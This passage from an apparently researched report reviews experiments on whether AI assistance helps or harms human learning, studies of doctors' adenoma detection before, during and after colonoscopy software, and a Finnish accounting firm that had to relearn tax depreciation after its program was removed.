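Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use any AI tool they liked, and the rest could use none. Immediately afterwards, all of them took a five-question test without AI. The students who had worked without AI averaged 56.3%, and those who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher, or one more correct answer for every three students. They were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. They also broke the rules more often during the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

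AI did not reduce the total time these students spent learning. They spent 12% less of it on writing and 10% more on reading and searching, and they most often asked the chatbot to explain things. Students who mainly had it write for them produced better essays on the day, but the improvement had disappeared a week later when they wrote alone. AI access was beneficial on average, but here too the effect depended on how people used it.

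*Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit that is harder to explain, because the AI users made less effort. The researchers taught 2,238 people five principles of good professional writing, then had some of them practise by rewriting a poor cover letter. One group had an AI tool that instantly produced an improved version, and they typed only about a quarter as much as people who practised alone. When everyone later rewrote a different letter without AI, the AI group's letters were better than those of people who had practised alone by 0.38 standard deviations, and by 0.41 the next day.

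A follow-up experiment suggests why. People who saw an AI-written example without practising improved as much as those who had used the tool. In the earlier experiment, people who had practised alone did no better a day later than people who had not practised. A few minutes of rewriting a letter without feedback evidently taught them very little, so using the AI displaced no useful practice and gave people a good example to copy. An AI model scored the letters, but its ratings agreed closely with those of trained people in a sample of 30. Readers were also slightly more likely to pick the AI group's letters for a job interview.

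Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested a task closer to office work. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina, some of them using AI, to diagnose a problem at an imaginary business and write to their boss about it. Straight afterwards, all participants had to identify the cause and recall details of the case without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

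This is a weak test of whether people could do such work alone, because the questions were about the case they had just finished. Someone who had read the chatbot's diagnosis could repeat it without being able to diagnose another business. The gain did come from the open question about the cause, and there was none on the multiple-choice questions. Cruces and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say the gains "carry over", avoiding the word "learning".

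### Why the results differ

The table leaves out the chess experiment, because both of its groups had AI.

| Experiment | Task | Did people have the skill already? | Time of unassisted test | Difference after using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | Yes, from school | At once | 6 points lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | School mathematics | Still learning it | After practice sessions | 17% lower |
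| Shen and Tamkin | New programming library | No | At once | 4.15 of 27 points lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Unfamiliar technical topic | Mostly no | At once and after a week | 6.7 and 5.1 points higher |
| Lira and colleagues | Cover letters | To some extent | Same session and next day | 0.38 and 0.41 standard deviations higher |
| Cruces and colleagues | Business problem | To some extent | At once, on the same problem | No harm, small gain for the less educated |

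The delay before the test does not explain the disagreement. Gains lasted a day in one experiment and a week in another, but harm can last too. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 Brazilian business students to learn about AI with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5% and the others 68.5%. The reported statistics imply that only about 85 students took the test, and the missing ones could have changed the result. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the chess players with the button were also still behind in a test weeks after the training.

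The task and the type of use explain more. AI seems to do harm when it takes over the part of the work that people learn from. Students practise fractions by solving a problem and then seeing the correct answer, and they lose that practice when a chatbot supplies the answer. Programmers learn to debug by struggling with broken code. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, by contrast, AI mostly took over drafting sentences, and the students used the time saved to read about the topic they would be tested on.

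This interpretation was made after the results were known, and an experiment with logic puzzles suggests that it can't be simplified to "less help is safer". Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, asked people to put six objects in order from a set of clues. They randomly gave some people a simulated AI that would reveal the position of one object and others an AI that would reveal three. Once the AI was gone, people who had been able to see three positions did about as well as people who had never had it. Those who had been able to see only one did worse, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.08). A randomly chosen position gives away part of the answer but doesn't show how to reason, so a small amount of this help may interrupt people's thinking without teaching them anything.

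Most of these experiments had people learn or practise something new, so it is harder to assess whether they had the skill beforehand. Only Liu and colleagues clearly tested an old skill, and only for about 15 minutes. The trials therefore provide much more evidence about never-skilling than about deskilling. The main evidence on people who had practised a skill for years before AI arrived comes from doctors performing colonoscopies.

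The experiments were also short. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* describes research that followed students before and after they started using AI. Within six months, their homework scores rose by 18% while their monthly closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. On entrance exams, the decline reached its full size of 18% to 24% after about two years. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, and those who took it up may also have been changing in other ways. But if the estimate is roughly right, an experiment lasting an hour would miss most of the effect.

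### Lost skill, missed learning or less effort

A low score after AI use can mean that people have lost a skill, that they never gained it, or that they are not trying as hard. People who lost the skill or never gained it need training, but people who are not trying as hard might need only a good reason to try.

Shen and Tamkin's programmers are a clear case of missed learning, since none of them knew Trio when they started. The logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) are another. The study tested people's speed and accuracy at similar puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could get AI help for a few points. Those people improved by 1.32 correct placements a minute between the first test and the last, while people without AI improved by 1.95. The difference was statistically weak, and even taken at face value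 it means that the group with AI learned less, not that it got worse, since on average its members were better at the puzzles at the end of the session than at the start.

In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment, people who had asked for answers solved a smaller share of the final problems than of the opening ones, by 11 percentage points. This looks more like a case of lost skill, because adults learn fractions at school, but they are unlikely to have forgotten how to do them within 15 minutes. In Arthur and colleagues' review of skill decay, the average loss after less than a day was about zero. The people who worked alone solved roughly the same share at the end as at the start, despite practising in between, which suggests that the final problems were harder. Those who had copied answers faced these problems without having practised, so they had missed a chance to relearn fractions,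 which many probably hadn't done for years.

The chatbot group may also have stopped trying. Participants could skip any problem, and in the first experiment the chatbot group skipped 20% of the final problems while the other group skipped 11%. In the reading experiment, the figures were 8% and 1%. Liu and colleagues conclude that AI reduces persistence, perhaps because people who have just had instant answers come to see ordinary work as slow. In the better-controlled fraction experiment, however, the difference was only 3 percentage points (10% against 7%) and could easily have been due to chance.

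Skipping alone cannot explain the lower scores. The extra problems that the chatbot group skipped account for at most 9 of the 17 points in the first experiment, 3 of the 6 in the second and 7 of the 13 in the third, assuming the group would have solved all of them. The rest of the gap came from problems that people attempted and got wrong. These wrong answers could still reflect low effort, since someone can type a careless answer as easily as skip the problem.

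Liu and colleagues paid all participants the same amount regardless of how many answers they got right, and told them so. Glessmer objects that people who take online studies for a living had a strong incentive to finish quickly, especially after the researchers encouraged them to use AI and then removed it without warning. Participants who worked alone were paid the same way, so the flat fee cannot by itself explain the difference between the groups. But it may have made the difference larger than it would be at work, where people usually have to answer for their mistakes.

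The trials that found no harm rewarded good results. Contractor and Reyes tied students' earnings to their performance, Lira and colleagues gave a bonus for the best 10% of letters, and Cruces and colleagues gave gift cards to those who scored well. Low effort may therefore account for some of the harm in other trials, although the tasks also differed. It does not explain the chess result well, because the players had belonged to clubs for at least a year and wanted to improve, and some told the researchers they knew the button would not help them win later games.

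*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues, is probably the best-known study in this area, but it adds little on this point. The researchers recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. Only a small part of the original group returned for the final session, in which people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it. Critics have objected to drawing strong conclusions from so few people, and Liu and colleagues also class the study as small-sample evidence. Even a reliable difference in brain activity would not show whether the writers had lost an ability or were just less involved in the task.

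An experiment could separate effort from skill by paying some people well for each correct answer after the AI is removed. If their scores rose to match those of people who had never had AI, they must have kept the skill. None of the experiments described here did this.

### Good scores with AI, weaker scores without it

An organisation that wants to know whether its staff could take over from an AI system usually has records only of their performance with it. The second logic-puzzle study shows how such records can mislead. Wu, Belem and colleagues used people's performance in the middle period, when AI was available, to predict how they would do alone afterwards. People who had not asked for help made 0.15 more correct placements a minute than predicted, while those who had asked made 0.22 fewer, a shortfall of about 6% of their actual average.

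That error is small, but a simulated AI that reveals one position at a time gives limited help. The error can be far larger when the AI does most of the work. In Bastani and colleagues' school experiment, the ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by almost half, but its users did worse in the test than students who had never had AI. Anyone judging by the practice grades would have expected them to do better.

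People's scores with AI may also be a poor guide to who would do best without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) studied people playing a game with and without AI help. Among 97 players, those who scored higher with the AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31), probably because players who simply followed the AI's advice did well while they had it but learned little. If something similar happened in an office, a manager who chose the best performers to run the work during an AI failure would tend to choose the wrong people. Asking staff whether they could cope might not correct the mistake, because the players who had used AI were more satisfied than the others with their unassisted rounds, although they did not do reliably better in them.

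How people worked was a better guide. Cruces and colleagues compared participants who had all relied heavily on AI but spent different amounts of time on the business problem. Their reports were equally good, but those who had spent longer scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on the questions afterwards. In the logic puzzles, Wu, Belem and colleagues found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help, while the number of times they asked made no clear difference. More conscientious people may both take longer and learn more, so neither result proves that slowing people down would preserve their skills. But an employer could record how long staff work on a case before they open the AI's answer, and that would probably be a better guide to their skills than the quality of the finished work.

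### How long a shortfall lasts

None of these experiments retrained people after taking the AI away and then tested them repeatedly to see whether they caught up. The experiments therefore show that people can perform worse when AI is first removed, but not that they fail to recover. The chess experiment comes closest to showing this, because the players with the button were still behind weeks later, but they got no extra training to close the gap. Barcaui's students had no warning of their test, so they had no reason to revise for it.

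To measure recovery, researchers would have to test people before they used the AI, remove it after a long period of use, and then count the hours of practice each person needed to get back to the earlier standard. Comparing those hours with the hours complete beginners need to reach the same standard would show the savings, meaning how much less practice people need when they have learned the skill before. For people who never had the skill, researchers would test whether they learn it as fast as beginners who have not used AI, or more slowly because they have got used to asking for answers.

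Recovery probably depends on how much learning the AI replaced. Shen and Tamkin's two programming tasks took less than 35 minutes, so even the programmers who scored worst could probably have learned the material in an afternoon. A trainee who had let AI handle the difficult cases for three years would have far more to learn, and might have to learn it while already responsible for the work.

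## Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

Colonoscopy is the best-studied case of experienced professionals handing part of a perception task to AI in their everyday work. A doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it slowly back while looking for polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which are benign but can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that in a single examination doctors miss about 26% of all adenomas and 9% of advanced ones, which carry the highest risk of cancer.

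### What the software does and what the detection rate measures

Detection software analyses the camera's picture while the doctor works. A neural network that has learned the shape and structure of polyps draws a box on the screen around anything suspicious, and the doctor decides whether it is a polyp. The software cannot find a polyp hidden behind a fold the camera never reached, so the doctor still has to steer the camera and expose the whole lining. The doctor delegates the task of noticing things that are already on the screen. The boxes are often wrong. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, though most last only a moment.

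The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. A pathologist examines the tissue, which provides an independent check on what the doctor found. If two groups of patients are alike, a lower rate in one implies more missed adenomas. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%.

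The rate has two weaknesses as a measure of skill. A patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one, so a doctor can stop looking after finding the first without lowering their rate. The rate also depends heavily on who the patients are. In the Polish study that began the debate about deskilling, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones.

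In trials, the software usually raises the adenoma detection rate. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. Results in routine practice are less consistent. Zhou's hospital at Stanford tried the software for three months and did not keep it. Doctors there found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the software and 41.8% without it.

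### The Polish study

Four Polish centres installed detection software in November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial, and from then on it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

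Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors still had the software on other days, so this measures their unassisted work during a period of AI use. It doesn't show how well they would have done after giving up the software for good, or how long they would have needed to get back to 28.4%. People often overlook this distinction. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, describes the result as a drop after withdrawal, "especially among less experienced endoscopists", although the study included no inexperienced doctors. Even Budzyń and colleagues, answering letters about their paper, wrote of reduced performance "following AI withdrawal".

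Doctors might find fewer adenomas on AI-free days because they have become worse at recognising them, or because they have got used to waiting for the AI to draw a box and may be looking less hard. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, asks whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had just changed their habits.

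Ordinary disuse is a poor explanation for the fall, because the doctors still did 648 of the counted examinations without AI in the later period, compared with 795 before. If the software caused the fall, it more likely did so by changing how they looked at the screen. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on such systems become less motivated and less focused without them. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the picture when the software was on, and a mammography study in which readers detected less when they expected computer support. Such a habit might disappear within days if the software were permanently withdrawn, or it might persist.

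Doctors may also have moved their effort elsewhere. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. A doctor who relies on the software to check each frame can concentrate on exposing more of the bowel and judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software fails. They recommend scheduled practice without the software and separate records of performance with and without it. There is little sign in the Polish figures that the doctors gained from such a shift, since they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations on days when the software was on.

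### Other explanations for the fall

The 25.3% detection rate with the software is also a reason to doubt that lost skill explains the fall, because it is lower than the 28.4% the same doctors achieved before they had any software. Rates fell on days with and without the software, as they would have if patients in the later months had fewer adenomas. Comparing the two kinds of day within the same months reduces the effect of changes over time, more than any other comparison here, and that gap was only 3 points, small enough to be due to chance.

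Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, suggesting that exposure to AI lowered the doctors' unassisted rate. They add that it may have done the same in the comparison groups of earlier trials, which would have made the software look better than it was. Zhou replies that testing this would require checking, for each trial, whether the doctors working without the software had used it at other times.

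Patients in the later period were younger (a median age of 59 against 62), which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for sex and for being over or under 60 made almost no difference to the result. The adjustment could not fully account for why patients were examined, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them. The earlier period also fell mostly in autumn and the later one in winter, and different people may come for examination at different times of year.

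Osmani points to workload, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and tired or hurried doctors may find less. But the count covers only diagnostic examinations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than this count. The suspension is a stronger reason to suspect that the patients changed, because people from a waiting list may differ from those the centres had been seeing. The study has no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

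Rates fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, could explain this, but it is a weaker explanation for why rates fell at all four centres.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports another objection, that neither the number of adenomas found per patient nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, as both should have if the doctors had lost skill. The objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is the same proportion as the fall in the main measure, though it is less certain (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas did stay the same, at about six per 100 examinations, so if the doctors were missing more growths, the extra ones were probably small.

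### The Norwegian study

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did take the software away. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and finally after its removal. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

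The table shows results from both studies. The Polish figures are for adenomas and the Norwegian ones are for polyps of 5 mm or more, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | AI off, but in use on other days | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
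| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software and lost most of that gain afterwards. Their final rate was 4 points above their starting rate, but this rise almost vanished once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. After the software was removed, two of the doctors with the lowest rates did only 17 and 25 examinations, while two with high rates did 112 and 132, which raised the group's overall rate.

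Even that comparison may overstate these doctors' skill in the last phase. Their patients in that phase were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, a condition in which doctors found few polyps. Both changes should have raised the detection rate. The doctors had also gained well over a year's experience since the first phase, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once the software is removed, which would reconcile their result with the Polish one. This is possible, but they did not observe it. Nobody tested the doctors without the software during the AI phase, so the study did not measure any loss of skill that could later fade. They also report a single rate for the whole period after removal, so if the doctors had struggled for two weeks and then recovered, the rate would have hardly changed.

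### Why the Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one

A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a large effect. The Norwegian study reports changes as odds ratios. The odds of finding a polyp are the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one, and an odds ratio of 1 means that the odds did not change. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Starting from 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a rate between about 23% and about 31%. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points, close to the 6 points in Poland, to a small gain.

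In the Polish study, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, which overlaps the Norwegian interval between 0.76 and 0.89. A true ratio of 0.8, which would lower a doctor's detection rate from about 28% to 24%, fits both studies. Comparing the two ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference between them might be due to chance. But the overlap does not show that the studies agree. The best estimate from Norway is a fall of about 1 percentage point. Part of that fall may come from a change in the patients, because fewer of them in the last phase were returning for checks after earlier polyps or cancer, and doctors find polyps in about half of such patients.

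The two studies also differed in what they counted. The Norwegian study excluded polyps under 5 mm, which the software seems to help doctors find. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which doctors found adenomas of 5 mm or less in 33.7% of patients with the software and 26.5% without it. If doctors who get used to the software's boxes mainly stop noticing tiny growths, the decline would appear in the Polish results but largely not in the Norwegian ones. The Norwegian doctors also judged the size of each polyp themselves, by comparing it with an instrument, whereas a pathologist had to confirm each adenoma in the Polish study.

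Finally, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have delegated much of the search, and so may have had little to lose when the software was removed. Their detection rate did not rise when it was on, which is what one would expect if they ignored it. Barkun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every box. Mid-career doctors did their own search and treated the software as a safety net. Most late-career doctors had stopped using it because they found the alerts distracting and rarely useful.

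The rate could also have stayed flat because doctors searched less carefully and the software made up the difference. In that case, it should have dropped once the software was gone, and it did not clearly drop. Light reliance is therefore the likelier explanation, but a record of eye movements or of how doctors responded to each box would be better evidence than the detection rate.

The less experienced doctors are more informative here because they did gain from the software. After its removal, their odds ratio compared with the first phase was 1.03, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34. Given their starting rate of 31.9%, that interval corresponds to a rate between about 27% and 39%, so they did not clearly lose the ability they had started with.

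### Three years in Japan

The best counterpart to the Polish study comes from a Japanese hospital that installed the software in half its examination rooms, so doctors kept working both with and without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, tracked adenoma detection there from 2021 to 2023 and matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Like Budzyń and colleagues, they measured how doctors performed without the software during a period when they also used it, but over three years instead of three months.

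Unassisted detection did not decline. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before the software was introduced improved even in the rooms without it, and those who started below 25% stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that regular use must steadily erode skill. But the study covers one centre, excludes novices and has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. According to the editorial in *Endoscopy*, developers of the software were also on the research team. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

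A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a more worrying conclusion from the study's supplementary data, in which doctors working without the software found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software's boxes distract doctors with trivial growths. But an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny adenoma, so the difference may instead arise because higher-risk patients were more often examined in the rooms without the software. If so, the unassisted rate in this study may overstate how well doctors perform without the software.

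The letter also questions what the detection rate measures. High rates have been associated with fewer later cancers, probably because doctors with high rates inspect the bowel thoroughly. If software raises the rate by pointing out tiny growths already in view, the rate may no longer be a good measure of the doctor's thoroughness. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors could manage without AI should therefore compare unassisted rates only with other unassisted rates, and look at larger lesions separately.

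### Doctors who learned with the software

A trainee who learns colonoscopy with the software might never learn to search without it, a problem called never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues compared six newly trained doctors in Poland on each doctor's first 1,000 examinations without AI. Three had used the software during their training, which involved at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and three had trained without it.

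When working without the software, the doctors who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other doctors. They found sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see, in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%. They also seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although inspection times are missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues think the doctors learned to look more carefully because of the frequent alerts. A box shows a trainee where to look, but the trainee still has to decide what is there, so training with the software may be more like studying a worked example than asking a chatbot for the answer.

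The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, makes this look more certain than it is. It is based on 6,000 patients, but the comparison is between three doctors and three others, who were not randomly assigned to their training. One unusually careful doctor could account for much of the gap. The result still counts against the view that learning with detection software must leave doctors dependent on it, particularly as the software was the same Olympus system that Budzyń and colleagues studied.

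### Other kinds of medical image

There is less evidence from other specialties. Of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraises, only the Polish colonoscopy study measured doctors' unassisted skill after they had used AI. The review was not exhaustive, and Sánchez classifies findings supported by only one study as signals to investigate further.

In Sweden, the MASAI breast-screening trial assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common. This is good evidence for the combined system. But radiologists who read far fewer images also get less practice, and the trial was not designed to test how well they read once the AI was taken away.

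Researchers have begun to study the withdrawal of AI in radiology. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* uses 980 chest CT scans to compare how often three senior radiologists detected lung nodules before AI was introduced and after its routine use stopped. Testing the same radiologists both times avoids confusing a change in skill with a change of staff. But with only three radiologists, it is hard to tell a general effect from one person's habits.

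### A trial that would settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a time with AI and for a time without it, in random order. This design would account for seasonal differences and changes in the mix of patients. But it works best when the effect of one period ends before the next begins, which is a drawback when the question is whether the effect of AI persists after its removal.

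A randomised withdrawal trial would suit the purpose better. Researchers would first measure every doctor's work without AI for several months. Most of the doctors would then use the software for a year or more, with regular AI-free days on which the researchers kept measuring them, while a comparison group carried on without it. The researchers would then randomly assign the users either to lose the software completely or to keep it. They would continue to measure everyone's unassisted work in short blocks, for example in the first week, the first month, and then monthly for half a year. The trial would need many doctors because each doctor may lose or keep the skill, and adding patients for the same few doctors would not be enough.

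The researchers would have to assign patients to days at random, so that easier cases did not end up mostly in one group. Besides adenomas confirmed by a pathologist, they would record the size of each growth, the time spent inspecting the bowel and, if possible, the doctor's eye movements. For some patients, a second doctor could repeat the examination straight away to count the growths the first had missed.

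The timing of any recovery would help distinguish between explanations that existing studies leave open. If unassisted detection fell while the software was in use on other days and returned to normal within a week of its removal, the doctors had probably been paying less attention. A gradual return over several months would suggest relearning, and hospitals would know how long a recovery period to plan for. If detection stayed low for the whole six months while the comparison group held steady, the doctors would have lost something that ordinary practice does not quickly restore, and the next step would be to test whether retraining restores it.

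## Organisations that had to take the work back

Hospitals can compare detection rates before and after they install software. Most other organisations that have had to manage without a system measured nothing beforehand, so the evidence about them comes from interviews, incident reviews and company statements. These sources are little help in judging how much skill anyone lost, but they are better for learning what experiments leave out, such as who noticed the problem and where the firm found somebody who still knew the work.

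The Finnish accounting firm is the most detailed case, and researchers found it by accident. In 2016, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues were interviewing the firm's staff about automation in general when three accountants mentioned struggling with a task that a program used to do.

### The accountants and their software

The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books of other companies, including energy producers that own many buildings and machines. Accountants spread the cost of these assets over several years as depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation a company records in its own accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax. Suppose a company records €20,000 for a machine in its accounts but claims only €15,000 against tax that year. It keeps the other €5,000 "on the shelf" to claim in a later year, and somebody has to track which asset it belongs to. If nobody does, the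 differences build up until the accounts and the tax reports no longer match, and by then the cause is hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance on this, so accountants learn it mostly on the job.

The firm's accountants did much of this work by hand until the firm bought a specialised program. The 2018 paper says they used it for over a decade, but the fuller 2023 paper says the firm introduced it in 2008 and removed it in 2015. The accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method. The program calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences to the right assets and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and one accountant recalled pasting these into replies without much thought.

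The program's users had no reason to doubt it. Neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about its reports, and the vendor updated it whenever the law changed. Looking back, an accountant whom the researchers call Sue insisted that "there was no danger", because the program worked.

The firm took some precautions. It made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching them to the others. The program could show how it had calculated a figure, and the vendor ran training courses. But the outside courses were compulsory only for that one accountant. Nobody tested what the other accountants knew, and they rarely opened the program's explanations. Amy, who had never done the work by hand, remembered not paying attention during internal training because the program would apply any new rule anyway.

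### How the missing step came to light

Managers removed the program in 2015 because they wanted a single accounting system for the whole firm. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the work in Excel. They had told the planners which features they wanted, but could not ask for ones they did not know existed. According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, one accountant recalled that the planners had left out the allocation of depreciation differences, which they took for a "luxury feature".

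The designated expert disliked the decision to withdraw the program and left soon afterwards, so the firm lost the person it most needed to take the work back. A firm that relies on one employee for all its remaining knowledge of a task should expect this, because that employee is likely to care most about how the task is done.

The tax agency and the firm's clients noticed the errors before the accountants did. One paper dates this to some months after the switch, the other to about a year after. By the time the accountants understood the cause, two years of differences were missing, and clients had asked how they could trust the firm's figures. Consultants from the program's vendor traced the missing differences and produced correct reports. One accountant thought the firm would have faced sanctions without their help.

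The deskilling had stayed hidden because people who had forgotten the task, or had never learned it, produced the same reports as people who still understood it. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Jacob Sherson, who directs a research centre on human-AI work at Aarhus University, says that deskilling will be "visible only in hindsight".

The Finnish case suggests this is too pessimistic. The head of the accounting centre, who knew fixed-asset accounting well, asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant replied that they came from the program's report. Any manager could have asked that question in 2012, and the answer would have revealed the problem three years before the program was removed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues similarly propose that managers look at whether people follow the steps of a task and check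 its results, since skill itself is hard to measure.

### Why reliance kept growing

The 2023 paper explains the loss with a causal-loop diagram, in which arrows show how each factor raises or lowers another. Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a loop. *Balancing loops* counteract a change, as a thermostat does, and *reinforcing loops* amplify it.

The diagram begins with a burdensome task. Accountants can ease the burden by working attentively and getting better at the task, which takes time, or by letting the software do it, which helps at once. Both routes are balancing loops. The trouble comes from a side effect of the quicker one, which creates a reinforcing loop:

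1. The accountants rely on the software, and their workload falls.
2. Because they see no errors and hear no complaints, they become complacent.
3. They pay less attention to the task. They stop following what the software does at each step, stop keeping up with the rules, and send off its reports without checking them.
4. They forget what they knew and do not learn what has changed, so their skill declines.
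5. Doing the task by hand would now be harder than before, so they have more reason to leave it to the software.

The managers' response creates a second reinforcing loop. Accountants spend the time they save on other work, and the firm does better. Its managers see no problem and no business reason to enforce training, so the accountants pay even less attention to the task. Outside pressure can interrupt this loop. For example, hospitals may have to maintain their staff's skills because the public expects it.

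The accountants relied more on the software because it rarely failed and could handle difficult cases. Its explanations could have helped them follow the work, but they also reassured the accountants that an explanation would be there if they ever needed one. Offering explanations is therefore not enough to preserve skill if nobody has to read them.

The diagram's fifth step is weak because it treats the burden of the task as a single factor, when the accountants' case involved two. The burden they felt each day stayed low, while the burden they would face if the software disappeared grew without their knowing. It is not obvious why a burden that nobody feels should make people rely on software more. It may do so whenever an unusual case comes up that they might otherwise work out themselves, because they have become less able to. But by all accounts these accountants relied on the program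 almost completely from early on, and that alone would explain why they forgot the work.

"Complacency" is a slightly unfair word for what the accountants did, because they trusted a program that was right, and checking it would have taken time for no visible benefit. The managers made the more consequential mistake when they removed the program without finding out what it did. To test their diagram, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues showed it to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who recognised the problem and found the diagram useful. Their response makes the diagram more credible as a description, but it doesn't test whether each factor causes the next. The diagram also has no numbers for predicting how fast a skill will fade.

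### How the firm relearned the task

The accountants and their managers used several methods at once:

- The accountants read tax law, professional literature and the old program's manual, which they had largely ignored while they had the program.
- They reverse-engineered the program. They could still open its records for long-standing clients, so they compared its past figures with their own calculations and copied its tax form into Excel to work out the logic.
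- They solved example cases together in workshops and wrote manuals for colleagues and newcomers.
- The firm sent them on Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time attendance was compulsory.
- For the hardest cases, the firm paid the vendor's consultants.

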